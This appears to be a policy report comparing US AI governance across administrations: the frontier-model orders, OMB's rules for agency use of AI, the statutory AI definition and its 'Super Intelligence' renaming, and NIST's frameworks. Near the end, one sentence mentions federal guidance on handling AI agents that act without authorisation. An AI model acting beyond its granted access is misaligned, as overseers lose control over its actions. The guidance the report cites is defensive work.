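| Publicity | Public criteria, reports to the government only | Classified criteria, framework unpublished as of 10 September | Public text |

The difference in trigger affects when the government learns about a model. Companies know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training, so the 2023 order could require them to report their plans. A benchmark can only be run on a working model. Developers can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but they choose whether and when to ask.

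Government testers with access to a model can try attacks that the company never considered, whereas a company's report contains only what it looked for and found. The 2026 order should therefore produce better evidence about hacking ability. It has no provision for reports on planned training runs, the security of model weights or the location of computing clusters, and its benchmark does not cover biological weapons. The accord covers biological risks but leaves the checking to the companies and their auditors.

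Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models first. There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the tests secret, since publishing a detailed cyber benchmark could help attackers or let developers train their models to the test. The case is weaker for withholding the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the government has not published either.

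In practice, the gap in legal force is smaller than it appears in the table. Commerce had to impose the 2023 duties, and the rule that would have made them routine remained a draft. The 2026 scheme is formally voluntary, but developers know what happened to Anthropic in June. That may push them to take part or make them wary of showing officials a model that officials could find alarming. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the directive's effects on industry compliance and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join.

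### Survival or a fresh response?

Some evidence suggests that the 2023 policy survived in substance. The Congressional Research Service found that certain tasks in the 2026 order were similar to those in Biden's. The two orders are most alike on cyber risk, because officials in 2026 were worried about AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws automatically, which was one of the three examples in Biden's definition. Biden had also told NIST to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

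The reasons officials gave overlap too. In announcing its proposed reporting rule in 2024, under Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the reports partly by the need for models that could withstand cyberattacks and resist misuse by foreign adversaries. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless sees a shift from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump.

Pre-release access also had a precedent, since Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. So when officials wanted to examine models in 2026, the government and the companies had already made this kind of arrangement. This is the best evidence of continuity, but the earlier arrangement was voluntary, whereas the duties in Biden's order were to be compulsory.

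The evidence for a fresh response is stronger. More than 16 months passed between the revocation and the new order, and the policy changed after a model with new abilities appeared. Trump opens the order by praising his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. The order uses a new term for the models it covers and has a new trigger. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA now lead, and Commerce is only consulted. The September accord likewise came after a run of incidents in 2026, and its form is closer to the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in July 2023 than to his executive order.

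The reporting duties did not survive in function, since neither 2026 document revives the reports on training plans, weights and clusters. The government did resume the older practice of examining models before release, in a weaker and narrower form, when it had a reason to. Mythos explains the timing well, but not why officials chose early access over written reports or no action. The earlier agreements with NIST may have influenced that choice, but settling the question would take testimony from the people who drafted the order.

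The new scheme has no better legal protection than the old one. The next president can revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as Biden's order was revoked, and can ignore the accord without revoking anything.

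## Why did the rules for government's own use of AI survive a rewrite?

Biden's 2023 order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write rules for the federal government's own use of AI. OMB issued them in March 2024 as memo M-24-10, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The rules remained in force for about ten weeks after the order ended, until OMB, now under Trump, replaced them on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo kept most of the old structure but dropped several protections for people affected by government AI.

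### What OMB kept and what it cut

| Provision | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency, within 60 days | Same, with a slightly lower minimum rank at smaller agencies |
| AI governance board, at agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer | Chaired by the deputy head; meets at least twice a year; includes an equity official | Same chair; no minimum number of meetings; no equity official |
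| Public inventory of AI uses | Every year | Every year |
| Uses that need extra safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026, with an exemption for limited pilots |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them, and must report them to OMB | Same |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Removed |
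| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Removed |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Testing for unequal performance across demographic groups | Required | No explicit requirement |

M-25-21 merged M-24-10's two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, into one called "high-impact". Under M-24-10, systems in both categories needed an impact assessment, realistic testing, independent review and continued monitoring. Rights-impacting systems also needed checks for discrimination and protections for the individuals concerned. M-25-21's single list of duties keeps most of the general safeguards but much less of what applied only to rights-impacting systems. An agency must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

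*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), the most detailed comparison of the two memos, finds that they cover a largely consistent set of systems. (Sorelle Friedler helped write the Biden memo.) Both memos list uses that agencies must presume to be risky, such as predicting crime or deciding who gets benefits. The new list omits voting systems, a range of educational uses, and software that detects emotions or copies a person's voice or likeness. An agency could still class one of these as high-impact under the general definition, but it no longer has to explain a decision not to.

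Agencies can also now take a listed use out of the category more easily. M-24-10 reserved that decision for the chief AI officer, who needed a documented risk assessment and could not delegate it. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, though the officer can overrule the decision.

The presumption became narrower. It used to apply if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. It now applies only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the agency's decision. M-24-10 had already used that phrase in its definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, but a use on the old list counted as risky even if the AI only influenced the result, until the chief AI officer decided otherwise.

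The cuts to individual protections matter most when an agency gets a decision wrong. Suppose an agency stops someone's benefits after software flags the claim as fraudulent. M-24-10 required the agency to tell that person that it had used AI and how to contact the agency about it. Under M-25-21, the person may still be able to appeal to a human, but the agency does not have to mention the software, so the person may not know what to challenge. However, many of the old protections applied only where practicable, and agencies did not have to offer a human alternative when they used AI solely to detect fraud.

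M-25-21 still requires agencies to look for violations of civil rights law and to plan for reducing unlawful discrimination. The earlier memo, M-24-10, also covered "harmful bias" that no law forbids. Friedler and Selbst note that the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear. The new memo is about a third shorter, so ordinary editing may explain some of the missing detail, but they conclude that the cuts on discrimination were probably deliberate.

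The waiver rules changed less than Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) suggests. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Brookings describes public disclosure of waivers as an addition, but M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary of each one and the reasons for it.

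OMB rewrote its purchasing rules on the same day, replacing M-24-18 of September 2024 with M-25-22. According to Brookings, the new version kept the emphasis on competition, risk management and avoiding dependence on one vendor. It added a preference for American AI and barred vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Trump's OMB thus made a Biden-era safeguard stricter, since M-24-10 had only recommended that agencies consider such a contract term.

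### The inventory of AI uses

The yearly inventory is older than either memo. Trump created it in December 2020 through Executive Order 13960, which required agencies to list their uses of AI and set nine principles for those uses. Biden never revoked that order. In 2022 Congress wrote the inventory into the Advancing American AI Act, which also required OMB to draw on the order's principles when it wrote guidance. Biden's OMB then added details of the risks to the inventory and required agencies to mark their rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses.

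When Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, a 2022 Act and Trump's own 2020 order therefore still required the inventory. Agencies cite these older sources when they publish their inventories. The government's Biden-era *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* cites the 2020 order, the 2022 Act and M-24-10. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the 2020 order and the Act.

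The statute also brought in independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, which the 2020 order had left out. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* page has lists for both 2024 and 2025, so the Fed kept publishing after the change of president.

Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep gov't agency AI inventory* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sent OMB a letter while it was revising the memo, urging it to keep the inventories and minimum safeguards. OMB kept both, though there is no evidence that the letter was the reason.

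### What agencies have done under the new memo

Agencies still file AI inventories, and more do so than before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 21 contributing agencies in 2023 and 41 in 2025, when they reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 agencies and growth of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 figure at 2,133. The lower figure probably comes from an earlier version of the 2024 inventory.

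Part of the growth comes from a change in what agencies report. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventories also leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as they did under Biden, and Brookings notes that they do not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group.

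The 2025 inventories came out late. OMB moved the deadline from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026, citing a 43-day government shutdown. The Environmental Protection Agency missed the new date by about two weeks.

Evidence on the safeguards is more mixed. Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, compared with 351 marked as rights-impacting or safety-impacting the year before. The share of the inventory in these categories fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because of NASA's hundreds of research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

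Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that had a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained a label. The matching covered only uses whose names had not changed, but it suggests that most agencies simply carried over their old classifications.

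Agencies put another 110 uses, about one for every four labelled high-impact, in a new group for uses that were on the presumed list but that they had decided were not high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". Friedler told FedScoop that the test could serve as a loophole, because risky AI usually informs a human decision and it is hard to tell how much weight the person gives it.

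Agencies can narrow the high-impact category without changing M-25-21. The list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening applicants for federal jobs, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised in a memo that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

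Brookings found that more than 85% of the systems labeled high-impact and in active use lacked some of the required public information about safeguards. This doesn't show that agencies skipped the safeguards, which weren't due until April 2026, after the inventories were first published. Around that deadline, several agencies added detail to their entries, while others removed the high-impact label. Friedler also pointed out that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses of any agency, had published more about its precautions in 2024 than in 2025.

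It is hard to say how many agencies met the April deadline. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report on the waivers they grant, but OMB appears not to have published a government-wide total. There is also no public count of systems that agencies shut down because they did not comply. The earlier deadline is not a better comparison, because Biden's OMB could grant extensions and his administration left office seven weeks after the deadline passed.

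Later reports suggest that some agencies have trouble doing what the memo requires. M-25-21 gave the Small Business Administration until July 2025 to convene an AI governance board. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general said that it needed a board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A month later an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). That is one official's view, and the memo asks only for human oversight "suitable" to the use. But staff cuts could weaken the required oversight at any agency.

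Agencies still compile and publish the inventory, so it has clearly survived in practice. A reduced version of the safeguards remains in the rules, but the evidence that agencies apply them is weak.

### Continuity or weaker protection?

Brookings concluded in 2025 that the continuity between the memos was more striking than the change, and argued that agencies' investments in AI governance would keep their value under later administrations. The texts do show continuity in the structure of the rules. Friedler and Selbst agree, but give more weight to the loss of individual notice, the human alternative and the wider duties on discrimination. In FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the surviving requirements but questioned how faithfully agencies would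 follow them and whether DOGE would follow them at all.

These readings are compatible. An official running an agency's AI programme would have noticed little change, since the job and the board stayed the same and the form to fill in was similar. But someone whose benefits an agency stopped would have lost the right to be told that software was involved. How much people lost in practice is uncertain, because the original duties had applied for only four months and some agencies may never have carried them out.

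The rules survived partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on federal use of AI, and agencies must publish plans for following it every two years until 2036. Trump's OMB could rewrite the memo but could not withdraw it without replacing it. Friedler and Selbst add that the Act and the 2020 order both mention civil rights, which made it hard to delete the subject. OMB could still reduce it to vague wording.

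Chief AI officers probably survived because the administration had a use for them. In announcing the memos, the White House (2025) blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", and M-25-21 makes the officers responsible for promoting AI as well as managing its risks. Law does not explain their survival, because the Biden order that created the title had been revoked, though Trump's 2020 order had already given agencies a responsible official for AI.

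Friedler and Selbst offer a similar explanation for the memo as a whole. The government has thousands of different AI systems, from chatbots to a tool that detects invasive bullfrogs, so any administration that wants agencies to use AI will need a document that turns broad principles into tasks every agency can carry out. They also mention continuity of staff. Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official when the memo came out, had worked on AI policy in the first Trump White House and in Biden's.

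Civil-rights guidance for the private sector had none of these advantages. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, explained how employers could check whether hiring software rejected some groups more often than others. It removed that guidance from its website in January 2025. No statute required the commission to have guidance on AI, and the government did not need the guidance to run its own systems.

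The guidance also concerned disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason. Friedler and Selbst consider disparate impact much more important for AI than deliberate discrimination, since software can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. OMB's rewrite dropped the explicit duty to test for such disparities. Three weeks later, in April 2025, Trump declared in Executive Order 14281 that the doctrine "violates our Constitution".

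Some of Biden's civil-rights policy remained under another name. Friedler and Selbst traced parts of M-24-10, in places word for word, to the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. M-24-10 included the Blueprint's calls for testing before use and for human review of contested decisions, and M-25-21 kept shorter versions that federal agencies must follow under Trump.

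## Do legal definitions of AI outlast changes in official language?

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". To identify the technology he was renaming, he used the definition of AI that Congress enacted in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Biden's 2023 order used the same definition, and Trump adopted it in January 2025, three days after revoking that order. The definition has therefore outlasted a change of president and, so far, a change of name. The name change is only weak evidence of durability, because the new name is barely two months old and the president who chose it is still in office.

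### What the 2020 definition covers

Lawyers cite the definition as 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), its place in the official code of federal statutes. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces the text. Its first sentence has four elements:

- AI is a "machine-based system". A committee of officials that follows a written procedure is not AI, however mechanical the procedure.
- It works towards "human-defined objectives".
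- It can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions".
- Its output influences "real or virtual environments", so a program that only sorts messages in an inbox can qualify.

A spam filter has all four. On a literal reading, a thermostat does too, because it decides when to turn on the heating to reach a temperature someone has chosen.

The second sentence is narrower. It describes AI systems as using inputs from machines and people to perceive their environment, turning those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and using the models to formulate options. The wording can be read as a requirement, which would exclude thermostats because they don't build models, or only as a description of how AI typically works, in which case the definition may cover them.

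The definition applies only "in this chapter", the part of the code that deals mainly with federal AI research and its coordination. Other documents can adopt it by citing it. Biden did so in section 3 of his order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), and Trump did so in section 3 of Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025).

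An executive order can define its own terms, so both presidents could have written their own definitions. Their choice to cite an existing one is some evidence that it suits both parties, though doing so also saves drafters work. It is weaker evidence that the definition can survive a hostile government, because the definition didn't originate with Biden. Congress enacted it in the last weeks of Trump's first term, as part of a defence bill that Trump had vetoed for unrelated reasons, and Trump's officials had already endorsed very similar wording in an international agreement in 2019.

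Presidents sometimes issue orders about AI infrastructure without defining AI. Trump's July 2025 order to speed up data centre construction defines seven terms, but AI is not one of them. It covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for training AI, running it and a few related purposes. Because the order deals with buildings and power lines, an electricity threshold sets its scope better than a definition of AI would.

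### The "Super Intelligence" order

Trump signed an order giving AI a new name about a week after he proposed the change in a speech at the UN General Assembly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, he argued in the speech that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social-media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

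The White House published the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (No. 14434, 2026), on the day Trump and six technology companies signed their accord on frontier models. The order applies, as far as the law allows, to official letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies need not rewrite regulations, contracts or grants they have already issued, but in future documents the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, as quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page on Inside the Suits, a small website that tracks public statements.

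The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies and systems that "artificial intelligence" covers in section 9401(3). A spam filter that counted as AI in August therefore counts as Super Intelligence in a federal report written in October. However, Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

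The Department of Energy published a public page about AI in November 2024, under Biden. By October 2026, staff had changed its title and most of its text. The Department of Energy's *Super Intelligence* (2024) now describes SI as a field that includes machine-based systems able to "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This wording nearly matches the 2020 statute, so the old definition remains under the new title.

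### How far agencies have complied

The order sets no date for agencies to switch, so a page that still uses "AI" does not necessarily violate the order. Still, the White House was slow to update its own site. Its fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), appeared under a menu that read "Lead the World in AI". On 2 October, Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's site AI.gov. By 29 October, that site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI", but one link in the White House menu still read "AI.Gov".

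By early December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying, but several large agencies used both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on their sites. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its programme for the AI supply chain, first describes the programme as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but six of the twelve projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Names like these are awkward to change because scientists chose them and built acronyms from them.

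NIST announced that it was working to bring the term "super intelligence" into its communications, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Wiley also warned that federal language could diverge from the terms in international standards, state laws and company policies. A company may now have to track two terms for one product. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* makes the same point and adds that the two terms may not match in every legal setting.

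Nobody outside the federal government has to use the new term. Elon Musk and Michael Dell, head of the computer company Dell, adopted it within days. When Trump used it in a *60 Minutes* interview in November, the interviewer kept saying "AI". Trump has called people who keep the old term "the enemy", and in October he promised a further order or document "officially BANNING" it.

### California's counter-order

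California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order the next day. It directs state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence" regardless of "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Newsom's office announced the order under the line "Signs executive order declaring the obvious", according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

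On the same day as the order, which was partly a joke at Trump's expense, Newsom signed a group of AI laws that have practical effects. One forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker. Suppose a Californian employer and a federal agency both buy the same software for recommending dismissals. The state law that applies to the employer uses the term AI, while the agency's new policy papers call the software SI. The vendor has to check whether the two sets of rules cover the same product. For now they probably do, but only because the federal order refers back to a definition of AI.

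Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and the next governor can revoke his order, so it cannot settle the name "permanently", despite what the announcement says.

### The proposed change to the statute

The more serious part of Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation that would define Super Intelligence in federal law and consider changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and no draft appears to have become public by 6 December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the order requires him to send the draft to the president but doesn't require him to publish it.

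Congress would then have to pass it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has guaranteed that from next year Congress will not use the new term, except for frontier language models that have reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence".

Lieu's exception points to a danger in redefining the term. Little would change if Congress only renamed the old definition. But if it replaced section 9401(3) with a definition of Super Intelligence close to the industry's, most of today's software would fall outside it. Wiley's lawyers expect the proposal to affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. A narrower definition could shrink all of these programmes at once and change the meaning of older orders that cite the section.

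A new president could drop the new name on the first day, and names the parties disagree about have not lasted well. Obama's administration renamed Alaska's Mount McKinley as Denali in 2015, and Trump changed it back in January 2025. A successor who restored "artificial intelligence" would not need a new definition, because the old one is still in the statute.

### How one definition spread to Europe

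Congress took the wording of its AI definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In May 2019 those members, including the United States, adopted a set of AI principles that included a definition of AI. The first sentence of the American statute repeats the OECD's first sentence almost word for word. The second comes from an explanation by an OECD expert group. The experts had written that a system might build its models by machine learning "or manually", and Congress's one change was to omit "or manually".

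The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both of 2024, took up the new version. (The Council of Europe is a human-rights body with 46 member states, separate from the EU.)

| Element | OECD, 2019 | US statute, 2020 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
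| Method | Not in the definition itself | Automated analysis produces models | System infers how to generate outputs from its input | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Same | Adds "content" | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| Autonomy | Systems operate with varying levels | Not mentioned | A separate sentence notes that levels vary | Part of the definition |
| Learning after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in "adaptiveness" | System "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

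The convention's definition is nearly identical to the OECD's 2023 text. One small difference is that outputs "may" influence an environment, where the OECD has "can".

Two of the 2023 changes reflect how modern systems work. Adding "content" removed doubt about whether the definition covers chatbots that write essays and image generators that make pictures, since neither output is obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" covers systems that learn their goals from training data without anyone writing them down.

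The US statute has neither change. A lawyer could therefore argue that an image generator falls outside section 9401(3), though the argument would probably fail, since such a program can be described as predicting what picture fits a request. Congress made the definition hard to repeal by putting it in a statute, but that also made it hard to update. The US text still reflects the OECD's 2019 definition, which the OECD has since revised.

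The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, defined AI as software made with techniques on an attached list, which included ordinary statistical methods. Critics objected that this definition would cover a great deal of simple software. EU negotiators reached their final deal in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition, and adopted the OECD's wording. The Act's preamble gives international alignment as a reason. This is migration in the strict sense, with clear evidence of copying, although no government had dropped the OECD's text before the EU adopted it.

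Other legislatures have also followed the OECD definition. A 2024 California law gives AI a single meaning across several state codes, using the OECD's 2023 language about explicit or implicit objectives. Newsom and Trump disagree about the word, but their governments use two editions of the same definition. South Korea's AI Basic Act describes "artificial intelligence" in terms of human abilities such as learning and reasoning, but its definition of an "AI system" resembles the OECD's.

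### The other American definition

Federal law has a second definition, which Congress wrote before the OECD finished its own. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019 lists five kinds of AI, and anything that fits one of them qualifies. They include a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", one "designed to think or act like a human", one "designed to act rationally", and a set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task.

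To apply section 9401(3), a lawyer looks at what the system takes in and what it produces. The older definition, in section 238(g), often requires the lawyer to compare the system with a human being or work out what its designers had in mind. It could be read to cover even a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic that once required human thought.

This other definition applies to more of the government's day-to-day work than the better-known one. Congress used it in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and in the 2022 law that requires agencies to list their uses of AI. OMB used it in both memos on agencies' own AI, one under Biden and one under Trump. The main memo issued under Biden's 2023 order therefore defined AI differently from the order itself.

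It also leaves a gap in Trump's renaming. His order ties "Super Intelligence" to section 9401(3) alone, but an agency that publishes a list of its "SI" uses must still decide what belongs on the list under section 238(g). The term therefore has two meanings where the drafter wanted one, though the difference will rarely matter.

### Testing the definitions on Robodebt

A shared definition is useful if it lets governments and companies sort systems the same way. Most cases are easy, because large language models, face recognition and trained fraud detectors count as AI under any of these texts. The disagreements are about simple software that makes serious decisions, like the software used in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

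Robodebt was a system for finding people who had received too much in welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and honestly reported no income while on benefits from January to June, the software would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those with no work. It would then flag them as having hidden income and owing money. From 2015 the government used this method to unlawfully claim about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

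Robodebt was very probably AI under the OECD's 2019 definition. It was a machine-based system that made decisions affecting people's lives, with an objective that officials had set. The software did not learn from data, but the OECD's experts had explicitly allowed for models that people build by hand.

The averaging system would probably not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules "defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. Officials wrote the averaging rule and the computer applied it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions, but they do not bind the courts, so some doubt remains.

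Whether Robodebt counts as AI under American law depends on which definition is used. It fits the first sentence of section 9401(3) but fits the second poorly, because no automated analysis produced its model. Section 238(g) might cover it, but both OMB memos exclude software whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules".

The classification would matter in Europe because the AI Act treats AI systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, with duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A fixed formula would fall outside those duties even if it wrongly flagged far more claimants than a trained model that was subject to them. Other laws would still give the people affected some protection. EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions whether or not they involve AI, and Robodebt ended because it broke Australia's social-security law.

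The EU's definition and the OECD's 2023 definition are almost the same, but the OECD's explanatory notes accept that programmers can build an AI model by hand, while the EU's preamble suggests otherwise. Two regulators could therefore apply almost the same wording to the same program and reach opposite results. Most of the practical benefit of a common definition depends on the accompanying notes and guidelines, which governments have been less careful to align.

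### Does a definition last because it obliges nobody?

Section 9401(3) may have lasted so well because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. Companies have no paperwork to file under it and lobbyists have no reason to go to Congress about it, so its survival may tell us little about how to design a lasting policy. By the same reasoning, the officials who dropped Biden's reporting duties could keep his definition because it required nothing of them.

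The history of the AI Act supports this view. The Act's definition determines which products have to meet a long list of duties, and negotiators argued about it for more than two years and replaced the Commission's version. The American definition carried no such duties and met little opposition. If heavy obligations were attached to section 9401(3), people would probably fight over it too.

The usual argument is that a definition fixes the scope of later laws. People drafting a new statute look for existing language, so wording chosen when the subject drew little attention determines who is covered once it becomes contentious. This argument has some merit. Congress settled on its definition in 2020, when few people outside the field were paying attention, and two presidents have since built on it. Even an order meant to abolish the term "artificial intelligence" relies on the statutory definition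 of that term.

But American rules that impose real obligations have mostly relied on narrower terms. Biden's reporting duties applied only to "dual-use foundation models", and OMB's safeguards apply only to "high-impact" uses. In both cases the general definition of AI set only the outer limit, and nearly every system in dispute fell well within it. Changing a word of that definition, in section 9401(3), would not have changed which developers had to report to the Commerce Department.

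The general definition of AI matters most where a rule has no second test. The clearest case is the public federal inventory, where agencies must list their AI uses whether or not those uses are risky, but can leave out ordinary automation. OMB's exclusion of purely rule-based software determines whether many programs must be listed. Because that exclusion is in a memo, OMB could widen or narrow it with another memo, without changing the definition Congress enacted.

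## Do technical standards outlast the governments that ordered them?

A voluntary standard is more demanding than a definition because it describes how an organisation should work, although nobody has to follow it. NIST published the two best-known American standards that bear on AI. Its Cybersecurity Framework dates from Obama's second term and has been through three changes of president, and it gained legal weight after the first. Its AI Risk Management Framework has been through only one. NIST has been rewriting that framework on the Trump administration's instructions but appears not to have published a new version.

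### The Cybersecurity Framework

Obama ordered the Cybersecurity Framework because Congress had failed to pass a law. Bills to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, died in the 2011–12 Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013), he gave NIST a year to write a framework for reducing cyber risk and told it to use voluntary standards and industry practice "to the fullest extent possible". The order gave regulators no new powers, but they had to report whether they could already impose requirements based on the framework. The Defense Department and the government's purchasing agency also had to advise on writing security standards into federal contracts.

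The first edition, published in February 2014, sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each function, it listed outcomes and cited more detailed standards on how to reach them. For example, a water company might find that former contractors can still log in to its pumps. Under the framework, the company should control and review who has access, but the framework sets no deadline for closing old accounts.

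Congress wrote the work into law in December 2014. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 113–274* (2014) authorised NIST to support "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" standards for cyber risk "on an ongoing basis". It copied parts of Obama's order almost word for word, including the requirement for a "prioritized, flexible, repeatable, performance-based, and cost-effective" approach. The bill had support from both parties but authorised no new money. According to the summary in LegiScan's *US SB1353* (2014), it permits the work but does not require it. A later president therefore could not remove NIST's authority by revoking Obama's order, but could still tell NIST to stop.

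Trump instead extended the framework, which Obama had offered to companies as advice, by making it mandatory for federal agencies. "From this point forward, departments and agencies will practice what we preach," his homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said, according to MeriTalk. The White House's *Executive Order 13800* (2017), which Trump signed less than four months after taking office, says that "each agency head shall use" the framework "or any successor document". Agencies had 90 days to report how they would do so.

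In February 2024, under Biden, NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, which added a sixth function, govern, and addressed organisations of every kind instead of mainly critical infrastructure. Trump's 2017 order covered the new version without being amended because it included the words "or any successor document".

NIST has kept building on version 2.0 of the framework since Trump's return. In October 2026 it published a draft that reorganises its 2006 security handbook to follow the framework (NIST, 2026). The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gave AI developers ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act without authorisation, and labelled many of the practices with the framework's codes. The advice to give an agent only the access its task needs is labelled PR.AA-05, the code security staff already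 use for controlling access by people and devices. Inspectors general also grade federal agencies' security each year under headings taken from the framework. The framework has survived inside government by both the formal and the functional test.

This record is long, but it is an easy test because the parties did not fight over cybersecurity as they have over AI and discrimination. The Congressional Research Service observed that the proposals in Trump's order echoed those of the previous administration. Still, Trump could have kept the framework by doing nothing, but he chose to make agencies use it, which is better evidence of support than leaving an earlier order in place.

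### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI framework has a firmer legal basis than the older one. Under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, now in the U.S. Code, NIST's director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the first version on 26 January 2023. It can rewrite the framework, but only Congress can remove the duty to maintain one.

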